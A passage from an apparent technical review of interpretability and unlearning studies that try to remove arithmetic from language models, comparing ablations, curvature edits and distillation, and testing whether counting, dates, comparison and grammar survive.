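But this check leaves the skill in the model. When someone asks for 3 + 5, the model still does the whole calculation before the check discards the result. Anyone who can switch off the check gets the full skill back immediately, without any training. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but users of an open model can delete the check.

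The near-perfect selectivity is therefore weak evidence of how the model organises arithmetic. It shows that GSM8K questions are easy to recognise from the activations in one layer, as expected of short stories that end with a question about a quantity. The model answers questions outside the ranges normally. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method can't harm unrelated abilities, but the model may also still answer a sum in an unusual format. The MMLU score fell by 0.1 points, which suggests that most of the mathematics questions in MMLU were outside the ranges.

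The two methods also differed when Li and colleagues tried to remove one language from Llama 3 8B and keep six others, as measured by a reading comprehension test. Neuron Adjust worked well for removing English, Spanish and Hindi, but using it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused large losses in at least one other language, perhaps because those languages share neurons. Key Space Detection preserved the other languages better. This fits the idea that it only has to recognise a language, which is possible even when the neurons that process that language have other uses. MMLU scores fell by less than 5% with either method.

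### An edit aimed at memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) set out to stop OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, from reciting passages of that data. Their edit also made the model worse at arithmetic, although they didn't use mathematics to choose what to remove.

The method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Curvature is high in a direction if changing the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because small changes along them stop the model from reproducing the exact wording. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 on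 one passage in a million and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on all text has an average of 1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages and spare whatever the model uses all the time.

To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, they derived a set of input patterns vⱼ, each with a number μⱼ for how strongly it occurs on average. They also derived a set of output patterns uᵢ, each with a number λᵢ for how strongly the loss responds to it. The matrix is a weighted sum over all pairs of patterns:

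W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the pair (i, j) has curvature λᵢ × μⱼ

The edit keeps pairs in descending order of curvature until they account for at least 60% of the total, and sets the coefficients cᵢⱼ of the others to zero. Suppose there are two output patterns, with λ equal to 8 and 2, and two input patterns, with μ equal to 9 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

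Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25, and only the matrices that contain the vectors g and u from the neuron formula. The edit therefore changes what activates each neuron but not the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that trains a mask over single weights to make the model worse at a given set of memorised passages. The scores, in per cent, were:

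| Test | Intact | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Trivia questions | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |

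After the curvature edit, scores on the main tests in each group were 95% to 106% of the original for logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% for mathematics. The mathematics group includes two-digit addition and subtraction problems with no story, so the edit impairs calculation itself. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

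The failure can be narrow. In one of the printed GSM8K solutions, the edited model writes the same steps as the intact one and correctly finds 80 sheep in one city and 160 in another, but then writes 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. Only the tens digit is wrong, which is the typical kind of mistake that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B. Merullo and colleagues note that some of the edited model's solutions differ more from the originals.

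BalancedSubnet serves as a control for general damage. Both edits made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, BalancedSubnet slightly more so, but the curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points and BalancedSubnet lowered it by only 6.5. General damage of this size therefore does not fully explain the loss of arithmetic. Object counting, however, fell sharply under both edits and may be fragile.

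The curvature edit impairs more than arithmetic. It also lowered scores by 13 points on trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, but by only 4 when the model could read the answer in a source text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that it may calculate them with precise directions in weight space that it uses for little else. Either kind of direction would have low average curvature, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The average also depends on the text used to compute it. If more of the 20 million tokens were arithmetic, the directions used for sums should have higher average curvature, and the edit should remove fewer of them.

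### Forgetting multiplication and keeping addition

In the methods described so far, the text that represents other abilities is very different from mathematics, or at least doesn't consist of sums. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used much more similar text for the abilities they wanted to remove and those they wanted to keep. They tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction, using equations and short word problems for all four operations. They trained the 300-million-parameter model themselves on English text and arithmetic.

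They compared three ways of training the model to forget. Each one also trains it to preserve addition and subtraction:

- Gradient Difference reverses normal training on multiplication and division, so that the right answers become less probable.
- Maximizing Entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on those problems.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations in several layers towards a random direction on those problems.

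The results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

| Method | Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| Gradient Difference | 0.00002 | 18.3% | 0% |
| Maximizing Entropy | 0.00009 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
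| RMU | 0.000008 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

At the best settings, the model loses nearly all of its ability to multiply and divide, and its addition and subtraction scores fall by six to eight points. With Gradient Difference, a slightly lower learning rate removes almost nothing, and a rate two and a half times as high destroys addition as well. Both Gradient Difference and Maximizing Entropy needed only ten training steps.

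Because the equations and stories have the same form for all four operations, the loss can't come from a general failure to read word problems or write numbers. This is a much closer comparison than GSM8K against reading comprehension. But the model may have memorised its multiplication. The factors only go up to 20, so there are 400 possible products, and the half a million training questions on multiplication and division must have repeated each one many times. Forgetting 400 products is easier than forgetting a procedure that also works on new numbers. Lee and colleagues removed only one pair of operations, so the experiment doesn't show that addition could be removed without removing multiplication.

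A model's weights can also retain most of a skill even when its accuracy is low. Lee and colleagues trained the original model until its outputs closely matched those of a second model that had never learned multiplication or division. With further training on those operations, the original model recovered them much faster than the second model learned them.

The solution was distillation, which trains a new model with random weights to imitate the outputs of the model that had unlearned multiplication. The new model learns the behaviour present in those outputs, including addition, but has no old weights from which to recover multiplication. It resisted retraining much better than the model it copied, in some cases almost as well as a model trained without multiplication from the start. Copies of models treated with RMU were the weakest, probably because RMU had already damaged addition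 so much.

Training a copy from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

They then repaired the damaged model by distillation. For arithmetic, resistance to retraining improved meaningfully only when α was at least 0.55, which means shrinking every weight by more than half. By comparison, deleting 320 neurons changes less than a thousandth of a model's weights.

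### What a mathematical dataset contains besides calculation

GSM8K differs from a reading test such as RACE in more than the need to calculate. It has more digits and operation signs, its stories are about prices and quantities, and its solutions proceed in short steps to a final number. A method that removes the parts of a model used more on GSM8K than on RACE may remove parts that handle any of these features, because its selection rule does not favour the parts that calculate.

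Ablating a component whose role is known is much more narrowly targeted. Without L15H13, which carries the second operand, a Llama 3 model should still write sensible steps and get only the numbers wrong. The failure on the sheep problem looks like this, though the edit that caused it was unrelated to operands. The incoherent GSM8K solution from Christ and colleagues' pruned model looks like a broader loss.

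The studies differ in how they check their selection, as well as in whether they remove heads or weights. Bair and colleagues also chose heads by their effect on GSM8K, but their separate test on bare sums showed that the heads from Llama 3.2 1B weren't arithmetic heads. Without that test, they would have struggled, as Christ and colleagues did, to say what the model had lost.

Christ and colleagues regard the breadth of their method as an advantage. They argue that studies of how a model processes addition or subtraction don't identify the parameters critical to its mathematical performance as a whole. This argument is reasonable if the aim is a model that can't solve mathematics problems, since such a model should also be unable to set up a calculation and hand it to a calculator. But the method is poorly suited to testing whether arithmetic itself is separable, because a weight can be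 important for GSM8K without being involved in any arithmetic.

The choice of comparison text largely determines which of these a method removes. Reading passages contain few calculations but also fewer numbers than GSM8K, so comparing the two can make a weight that helps to read a price look mathematical. Separation is harder when the comparison text is more similar. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. They also noted that deleting neurons might remove a model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle prompts in the usual format of code. For mathematics, one could compare GSM8K with the same stories rewritten so that the answer needs no calculation, as Zhang and colleagues did for single sums with "42 nothing 34". The filter would then spare most of the weights that handle stories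 and numbers in general, and a test on bare sums would show whether the weights it still selects matter for calculation.

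## Whether other abilities with numbers survive

A model that can no longer add might still be able to judge which of two prices is higher, repeat a number from the prompt, work out a date or continue the sequence 4, 5, 6. Tests of these abilities are a stricter check of selectivity than reading comprehension tests, because they involve the same numbers as sums and often have a number as the answer. Bair and colleagues used no benchmark that measures these abilities separately. Most of the evidence comes from studies that started with one of these abilities and searched for the model components responsible for it.

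### Counting on

Finding the next number means always adding 1. In principle, a single attention head can do this, because it applies the same transformation to every token it attends to, and a fixed transformation can turn 5 into 6. Adding any two numbers also requires MLP neurons, so a model might still be able to find the next number after an ablation that stops it from adding arbitrary pairs.

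Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that produce the next item in an ordered list. The heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested heads on eight lists, including numerals, number words, weekdays, months and letters. They passed each item through the model's first MLP layer and one head, then compared the scores this gave to all the items in the list. A head counted as a successor head if the correct next item scored highest for more than half of the items.

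In Pythia 1.4B, the vectors for "2", "32", "second" and "February" share a component that marks a position ending in 2, and the other digits have similar components. Replacing the component for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" changed the head's top choice to "eighth". The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for addition also track the last digit. Counting on and adding may therefore rely on similar representations of numbers, even if different parts of the model do the calculating. If so, damaging those representations would harm both abilities.

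A successor head may not produce the next number alone, however. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, examined GPT-2 small on sequences of numerals, number words and months. For nearly all the numeral sequences, the model's running prediction was the last number in the input until the MLP in layer 9, and the next number in the sequence afterwards. Removing that MLP reduced the model's preference for the next number over the last one by 71%, while removing the successor head in the same layer reduced it by only 9%. They suggest that the head may just boost the answer or act as a backup.

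They also ran the most direct test of whether counting on and adding share components. For each type of sequence, they found a set of 80 to 90 heads in Llama 2 7B that matter for continuing it. They zeroed each set and tested the model on 50 prompts of each kind. The figures are the percentage of prompts that the model then got wrong:

| Prompts | Numeral heads off | Number-word heads off | Month heads off | 100 random heads off |
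|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences such as 1, 2, 3 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 3 |
| Two-digit additions | 98 | 100 | 100 | 32.8 |
| Two-digit subtractions | 96 | 92 | 94 | 20 |
| One-digit additions | 62 | 46 | 92 | 15.6 |
| One-digit subtractions | 72 | 46 | 74 | 12.4 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that counting onward, addition and subtraction share circuits. The two-digit rows are consistent with this, but each set contains about 8% of the model's heads, and removing 100 random heads breaks a third of two-digit additions. They tested only sequences and other mathematical prompts, so general damage to the model could explain part of the loss.

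The one-digit rows suggest that the sharing is incomplete. With the number-word heads off, the model fails on every counting sequence but still gets 54% of one-digit additions right. Random ablation harms one-digit addition more than counting, so the difference can't be explained by counting being more fragile. Some of the heads must therefore matter more for counting than for one-digit addition.

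Three heads, L5H25, L16H0 and L20H17, were important for all three types of sequence. None of them is among the arithmetic heads that Zhang and colleagues identified in the same model, though path patching can miss an early head such as L5H25. The reverse experiment is missing. It would ablate the arithmetic heads and test whether the model can still continue the sequence 4, 5, 6.

### Counting items

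Counting the items in a list is a different task, because the model has to find the items and keep a tally. Performance on object counting fell sharply under both edits that Merullo and colleagues compared, so their results don't show a clear link between counting and arithmetic.

A model can count correctly and still output the wrong number. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes such errors to a routing failure, in which information about the count inside the model doesn't reach the output properly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of character counting, in which the model encodes the correct count in early and middle layers and suppresses it in later ones. An ablation could therefore disrupt how the count reaches the output and leave the count itself intact.

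Another problem is low starting accuracy, which leaves little for an ablation to remove. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models answered only 13% to 29% of long-context questions correctly without written reasoning. When the models reasoned in writing, the study instead measured whether they retrieved the next relevant item. Intact models did so with 69% to 100% accuracy, and removing larger numbers of the selected heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads from the same layers.

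Counting in images also seems to depend on a minority of heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patched the heads of a vision-language model one at a time and found that 43 of 784 mattered. These results concern only counting, so they can't show whether counting would survive the loss of the arithmetic heads.

### Comparing two numbers

Comparing two numbers requires less precision than subtracting them. In "Is 1923 > 1987?", the first digits that differ determine the answer, whereas every digit matters in a subtraction. If an ablation let only rough information about the numbers through, subtraction could fail while comparison stayed accurate.

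Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied this task in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all at least 98% accurate on it. They paired each question with a version that swapped the numbers, changing the answer from "Yes" to "No", and patched heads between the two. In Qwen 2.5 3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effects. Adding a fixed direction to the output of either head shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", often by enough to reverse the answer.

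These heads appear to produce the result of the comparison, not just deliver a number. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the vectors along their two main directions of variation, and the "Yes" and "No" questions were mixed together entering layer 24 but clearly separate by layer 25. The plots cover only two directions in vectors with thousands of entries, so they could have missed a weaker signal from earlier layers.

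The evidence from Llama is more relevant because the best-understood arithmetic heads are in Llama models. In Llama 3 8B, the leading candidate for comparing numbers is L15H4, a different head in the same layer as the operand heads L15H13 and L15H3. Outside the Qwen family, however, information about which number is larger appears earlier and is spread over more components, so a single head explains less. L15H13 might also supply one of the numbers for a comparison. Ablating it and asking the model which of two numbers is larger would test this.

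### Copying a number

To repeat a number from the prompt, a model has to move it to the last position with an attention head, but doesn't have to combine it with another number. Removing the neurons that do the calculation should therefore leave copying intact, but removing the heads that move operands might impair it.

Arithmetic ablations provide little direct evidence, but it suggests that some copying survives. For example, Zhang and colleagues' ablated model produced two apparently copied digits. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports similar errors on bare equations, where the ablated model sometimes copied an operand and sometimes wrote a malformed number or a wrong result. That study chose its heads for their role in written reasoning, not arithmetic. Neither study shows that these models could still copy a number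 when asked to.

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) started with copying instead. Liu took GSM8K problems that small models had solved, began each model's reply with the reasoning it had written earlier, and had it add only the final answer. The reasoning usually ends with the answer, so the model can copy it. When Liu replaced that answer with a wrong number, Llama 3.2 1B copied the wrong number 91% of the time, even though the earlier steps were correct.

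Liu then zeroed the five Llama heads that attended most strongly to the answer in the reasoning. Accuracy fell from 99% to 79%, while zeroing five random heads had no effect. None of the 21 wrong answers was a verbatim copy, and 14 were exactly two or three times the correct answer. Liu interprets this as a sign that the model switched from copying the answer to recalculating it, and that the heads are used for copying rather than for arithmetic in general.

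This would be one half of a double dissociation, but the evidence is weak because the model still copies most of the answers. When Liu cut the reasoning off before the answer first appeared, the intact Llama got only 18% right, so it can rarely finish the calculation itself. An ablated model that gets 79% right must therefore be copying through other heads.

The errors also don't show that the model can still calculate correctly. To write exactly double or triple the answer, it must still have information about the answer or the numbers that produce it. If the reasoning ends with 6 × 3 = 18 and the model writes 54, it may have read the 18 and multiplied by 3 again, which is a correct but unnecessary calculation, or it may have made a mistake while redoing the last step. The 14 errors don't distinguish between these explanations. A test on bare sums with the same heads off would be more informative,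 but Liu's main experiments don't include one.

The result also depends on the replacement value and the model. With mean ablation, Llama's accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points, so much of the 20-point loss may come from using zeros as the replacement value. When Liu zeroed the top five heads in other models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy did not fall, and Gemma 2 2B's fell by about five points. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for most of the arithmetic ablations, copied a wrong final number in fewer than a third of cases.

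Bair and colleagues found GSM8K heads in Llama 3.2 1B that matter for word problems but hardly at all for bare sums. Liu's findings could still help explain why. Some of those heads might copy intermediate results from one written step to the next. Comparing their list of heads with Liu's would be a quick check, although Liu ranked heads only by how they read the final answer.

### Dates

Some questions about dates only require the model to find a year in the text, while others require an unstated calculation. For example, completing the sentence about the war that began in 1723 requires adding 5 to 1723, and Zhang and colleagues' ablated model completed it with 3 instead of 8. This failure suggests that the ablation also impairs addition in ordinary prose, which is what someone trying to disable addition would want. It is consistent with Naganna and colleagues' finding that the neurons for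 different formats overlap.

The ablated model's most probable digit was 3, followed by 6, 8, 9 and 7. The last four all give a year after 1723. This one example is very little evidence that the model still tends to predict that a war ends after it begins, because four digits chosen at random from the nine other than 3 would all be above 3 about 12% of the time.

Calendar questions in Llama 3.1 8B share neurons with bare sums, and they may also depend on an operand head, L15H13. Feucht and colleagues found that the number of months to add reaches the last position at layer 15, which contains this head. Removing the head could therefore break "six months after August" as well as 6 + 8. Nobody appears to have tried this.

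A model can also get a date wrong after adding correctly. To find the month twenty months after October, it has to add 10 and 20, then convert 30 into June. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied its intermediate state into an addition prompt. The model then wrote the correct sum in 63% of cases. If a model names the wrong month after an ablation, the ablation could therefore have damaged the conversion rather than the addition.

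Removing just the three main counting heads of Llama 2 7B also makes it worse at questions about dates. Lan and colleagues tested 43 month questions and 41 day questions that the intact model had answered correctly. The ablated model got 37% of the month questions and 24% of the day questions wrong, compared with 13% and 9% when they removed three random heads. Asked for the date 26 days after August 19th, it answered September 12th instead of September 14th. This looks more like a miscalculation than a loss of knowledge about the calendar, because the month is right and the day is off by only two.

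### Evidence for each ability

Reading numbers, including recognising that "forty-six" means 46, may depend on the early number-related neurons that Llama-7B also needs for sums. There is even less evidence about estimation and unit conversion, which no ablation study appears to have tested after disabling arithmetic.

| Ability | Tested after an arithmetic ablation | Inferred from shared or separate components |
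|---|---|---|
| Counting on | Untested | Shares some heads with sums, but not all equally |
| Counting items | Untested | No clear evidence |
| Comparing numbers | Untested | Main candidate head in Llama 3 8B is not a known operand head |
| Copying numbers | Only a few wrong answers that look like copies | Late MLP layers matter much less than for sums in GPT-J |
| Reading numbers | Untested | Probably shares early neurons with sums |
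| Calculating dates | Failed in one published example | Shares addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Recalling dates | Untested | Facts and sums use different parts of GPT-J |
| Estimation and units | Untested | No evidence |

### A matched set of tests

A proper test would use the same numbers and the same form of answer for each ability. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide a useful model. They wrote the same expressions in numerals and in words, and also changed the instruction so that the model spelled out an expression or identified its first operation instead of calculating. A similar set for other abilities with numbers could look like this:

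| Ability | Example question | Answer | Requires a sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 46 plus 38 | 84 | Yes |
| Calculating a date | Began in '46, ended 38 years later; which year? | '84 | Yes |
| Reading a date | Began in '46, ended in '84; when did it end? | '84 | No |
| Copying | The second of 46 and 38 | 38 | No |
| Comparing | The larger of 46 and 38 | 46 | No |
| Counting on | The number after 46 | 47 | Only + 1 |
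| Reading | "Forty-six" in digits | 46 | No |
| Counting items | The number of words in a list of 12 | 12 | No |
| Estimating | 46 plus 38, to the nearest ten | 80 | Perhaps |

The last column matters because a model should fail tasks that contain a hidden sum if the ablation works. Questions about units also need checking for hidden arithmetic, since converting three weeks into days requires multiplication, but choosing metres over kilometres for the height of a door doesn't.

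The test should also compare questions that the model answers with similar logit margins before the ablation. Matching accuracy isn't enough, because a model can get two tasks right 95% of the time with much larger margins on one of them, and answers with smaller margins are easier to disrupt. The test should report how accuracy changes as more heads are removed.

Guessing affects the tasks differently. A model that picks one of the two numbers at random gets half of the comparisons right but almost none of the sums. Researchers can correct for this with

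score = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

so that 75% on a two-way comparison becomes 0.5. They should also record what the wrong answers are, since a copied operand, a sum with one wrong digit and a sentence without any number suggest different kinds of damage. With 50 questions, as in the tests on Llama 2 7B, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about four points. With 500 questions, it is just over one point.

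One control would ablate random heads from the same layers. Another would ablate the heads for copying or comparing numbers and then test addition. Llama 3 8B would be a good first model, because researchers have already found its operand heads and a small set of neurons necessary for addition.

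## Whether language and verbal reasoning survive

Most claims that an arithmetic ablation spares language depend on a few general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues removed five maths heads from each of six models, then tested the models on HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC Challenge and MMLU. No model lost more than 2.4 percentage points on any benchmark. These results are evidence about language only to the extent that the benchmarks can detect damage to it.

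### What the general benchmarks measure

All four tests give the model a set of options, such as four endings for a HellaSwag passage or yes and no in BoolQ, and check which one it gives the highest probability. A high score requires general knowledge and the ability to follow a short text, but the model never has to write a sentence. These tests could miss an ablation that makes a model lose track of a long argument, contradict itself or fail to plan an essay. Long answers are also more sensitive to small faults. If an ablation added a 0.2% chance of an error at each token, it would barely affect a test that depends on one choice, but about 45% of 300-token answers would contain an error.

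Research on layer pruning, which removes whole layers to make a model smaller, shows that multiple-choice tests can miss much of the damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the pruned model on answers written by the intact one. The pruned model kept about 90% of the intact model's accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and MMLU, but only 63% on tasks that require a written answer.

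An average over several benchmarks can hide damage too. When Bair and colleagues removed the coding heads of Qwen 2.5 7B, the average over the four tests fell by 3.7 points, but the HellaSwag score fell by 9.1. Removing the maths heads caused no hidden loss this large.

GSM8K provides some evidence that the models can still write. Without its maths heads, Llama 3.1 8B still solves 38% of the problems, which it could hardly do if it could no longer write several coherent sentences. But these solutions are short and follow a familiar pattern, and Bair and colleagues didn't test long explanations, plans or logic puzzles in words. The nearest result is from a different intervention. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit more than halved the score on multistep arithmetic without lowering the score on logical deduction.

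Programming would be another useful test, because a program is long and exact but may need little calculation. Bair and colleagues describe other tasks as relatively unaffected when the maths heads are removed, but their detailed tables contain no coding scores for models without their maths heads, and no maths scores for models without their coding heads. Their searches of Llama 3.1 8B found 11 different heads for GSM8K and 16 for MBPP, with none in common. This is weak evidence that the skills are separate, since two random sets of these sizes would not overlap about 84% of the time.

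### Written answers and given options

GSM8K requires a written solution and the general tests don't, so the maths heads might help the model write solutions rather than calculate. But Bair and colleagues score bare sums on given options, like the general tests, and Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B still fail most of them without their maths heads. The difference in format therefore can't explain the results in these two models. It might explain the results in Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy on bare sums barely changed, and in the Qwen models, which have no published results for them.

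The scoring may still be stricter for sums than for HellaSwag. Without the universal head L1H29, accuracy on bare sums fell to zero, whereas a model choosing at random among a few options would get some right. This suggests that the correct sum has to be the model's top prediction, which is harder than scoring the correct HellaSwag ending above three wrong ones. If so, the same amount of damage would lower accuracy more on sums than on HellaSwag.

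Format can also affect scores on the general tests. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the single head L0H14 lowers the MMLU score from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what random guessing would give, but lowers HellaSwag by only 1.5 points and slightly raises ARC Challenge. The model probably retains its knowledge of school subjects, since it still answers science questions in ARC Challenge. Bair and colleagues call L0H14 a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head and suggest that such heads may handle a format rather than a subject.

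They found no head like this in Llama 3.1 8B, but L31H14 in their lists may be a weaker example. It appears in two of the three lists for bare sums and six of the eight for hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but in none of the four for GSM8K. Sums have little in common with biology apart from the way this study scores them, so L31H14 may help the model choose an option. However, the much stronger L15H13 and L16H21 also appear in the GSM8K lists.

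### Finding circuits for sums and grammar

An ablation measures what a model loses. Researchers can also find the connections that are enough to compute a sum and test whether they are enough for grammar too. Kisako and colleagues did this for ten tasks in five models: three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | The answer to 2 × 1 + 3 | 5 |
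| Sums in words | The answer to two times one plus three | five |
| Word problems | A GSM8K story, with its original or changed numbers | 18 |
| Spelling out | 2 × 1 + 3 in words | two times one plus three |
| Converting to digits | Two times one plus three as a formula | 2 × 1 + 3 |
| Order of operations | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 × 5 | 2 × 5 |
| Sentence structure | The head word of the lowest constituent of "many students study" | students |
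| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet … | are |
| Pronouns | The mother cried because … | she |
| Categories | Roses, and other … | flower |

They treated each attention head and MLP layer as a node, and each connection from one node's output to a later node's input as an edge. For every task they wrote 500 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as 2 × 12 + 3 and 13 − 4 + 9. Each pair has a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one.

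Patching each edge directly would take one run per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the edges from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. The score of the edge from node u to node v is:

score = (output of u on the clean prompt − output of u on the corrupted prompt) · gradient of m at the input of v

or, in symbols,

s(u → v) = Δh_u · ∇_v m

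Here m measures success, for example the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The first factor measures how much the signal along the edge differs between the two prompts, and the second measures how strongly m responds to a change in v's input. If the signal differs by 0.5 in a direction where each unit raises m by 4, the edge scores 2.

This estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate, but the rate often changes between the two prompts. Kisako and colleagues therefore used a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over T points between the corrupted prompt x̃ and the clean prompt x:

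s(u → v) = Δh_u · (1/T) Σ ∇_v m(x̃ + (k/T)(x − x̃)), for k = 0 to T − 1

They used five points. Their main circuits contain the 2.5% of edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

They compared the circuits by structural overlap, the share of their combined edges that both circuits contain, and by cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit does another task. For example, to test a grammar circuit on sums, they ran a clean sum through the circuit's edges and gave all the other edges their values from the corrupted sum. As with ordinary faithfulness, the scale runs from 0 for the corrupted prompt to 1 for the intact model on the clean prompt.

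### What the circuits share

In both main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the circuits for sums in digits and sums in words overlap more than most pairs of circuits do, as do the circuits for the two conversion tasks. The circuits for sums and for spelling out overlap much less, even though their prompts contain the same expressions. The task therefore affects the circuit more than whether the expression is in digits or words.

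These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for six of the tasks in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
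| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Pronouns | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Categories | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Each arithmetic circuit works almost as well on the other kind of sum as on its own. Both fail almost completely on the pronoun and category tasks, while the three language circuits tend to do better on one another's tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate.

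The separation is less clear in the other direction, when the language circuits are tested on sums. On sums in digits, the sums circuit recovers only 0.58 of the model's performance, and the categories circuit recovers 0.34. The results for Qwen3 8B are similar, with 0.60 for the sums circuit and 0.23 to 0.29 for the three language circuits. The separation is much clearer in Gemma 2 2B, where the sums circuit recovers 0.41 and the language circuits at most 0.09. Perhaps in the first two models, any circuit that carries information to the last position helps somewhat with a sum.

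Circuit size also matters because a fixed 2.5% of edges may be more than an easy task needs, and the extra edges can help with other tasks. For Qwen3 8B, the researchers also used the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of performance on its own task. The spelling-out circuit then did worse on sums, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

The word-problem circuit does bare sums as well as the circuits found on sums, scoring 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 in Qwen3 8B. This would be expected if solving a word problem includes the same calculation. But the models had to answer without writing out steps and got only 11% and 37% of the word problems right, so this circuit may not describe how they normally solve them.

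Llama 3.1 8B does not seem to use the same circuit for sentence structure and the order of operations, although linguists have long compared the nested structure of sentences with that of formulas. The sentence-structure circuit scores only 0.12 on the order of operations, compared with 0.51 for that task's own circuit. The order-of-operations circuit scores 0.26 on sentence structure, compared with 0.75 for the sentence-structure circuit, and only 0.29 on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may combine several terms at once using heuristics, rather than work out the order of operations as a separate step.

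They also warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two skills are independent. A few shared edges may carry much of the information for both tasks, but a simple count weights all edges equally. Switching off the sums circuit could therefore damage grammar even if 95% of the edges differed. Cross-task faithfulness doesn't rule this out, because it measures what a circuit can do on its own. Kisako and colleagues did not switch off the sums circuit and then test grammar.

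### Grammar is not one circuit

Low overlap is also common between two grammar tasks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used the same method on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They started from the distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) between formal competence, which covers grammar and word meanings, and functional competence, which covers uses of language such as reasoning, recalling facts or following a story.

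Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between those for a formal and a functional task. A low overlap between the circuits for arithmetic and grammar is therefore weak evidence on its own that the two are separate, because two grammar tasks, such as verb agreement and pronouns, may also share few edges. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, separated the groups better, since formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The only task with numbers was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, so these results don't cover addition.

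If grammar has no single circuit, testing one part of it after an ablation doesn't show that the rest survived. A model could keep verb agreement but lose the ability to choose the right pronoun, and none of the four general benchmarks measures either ability separately.

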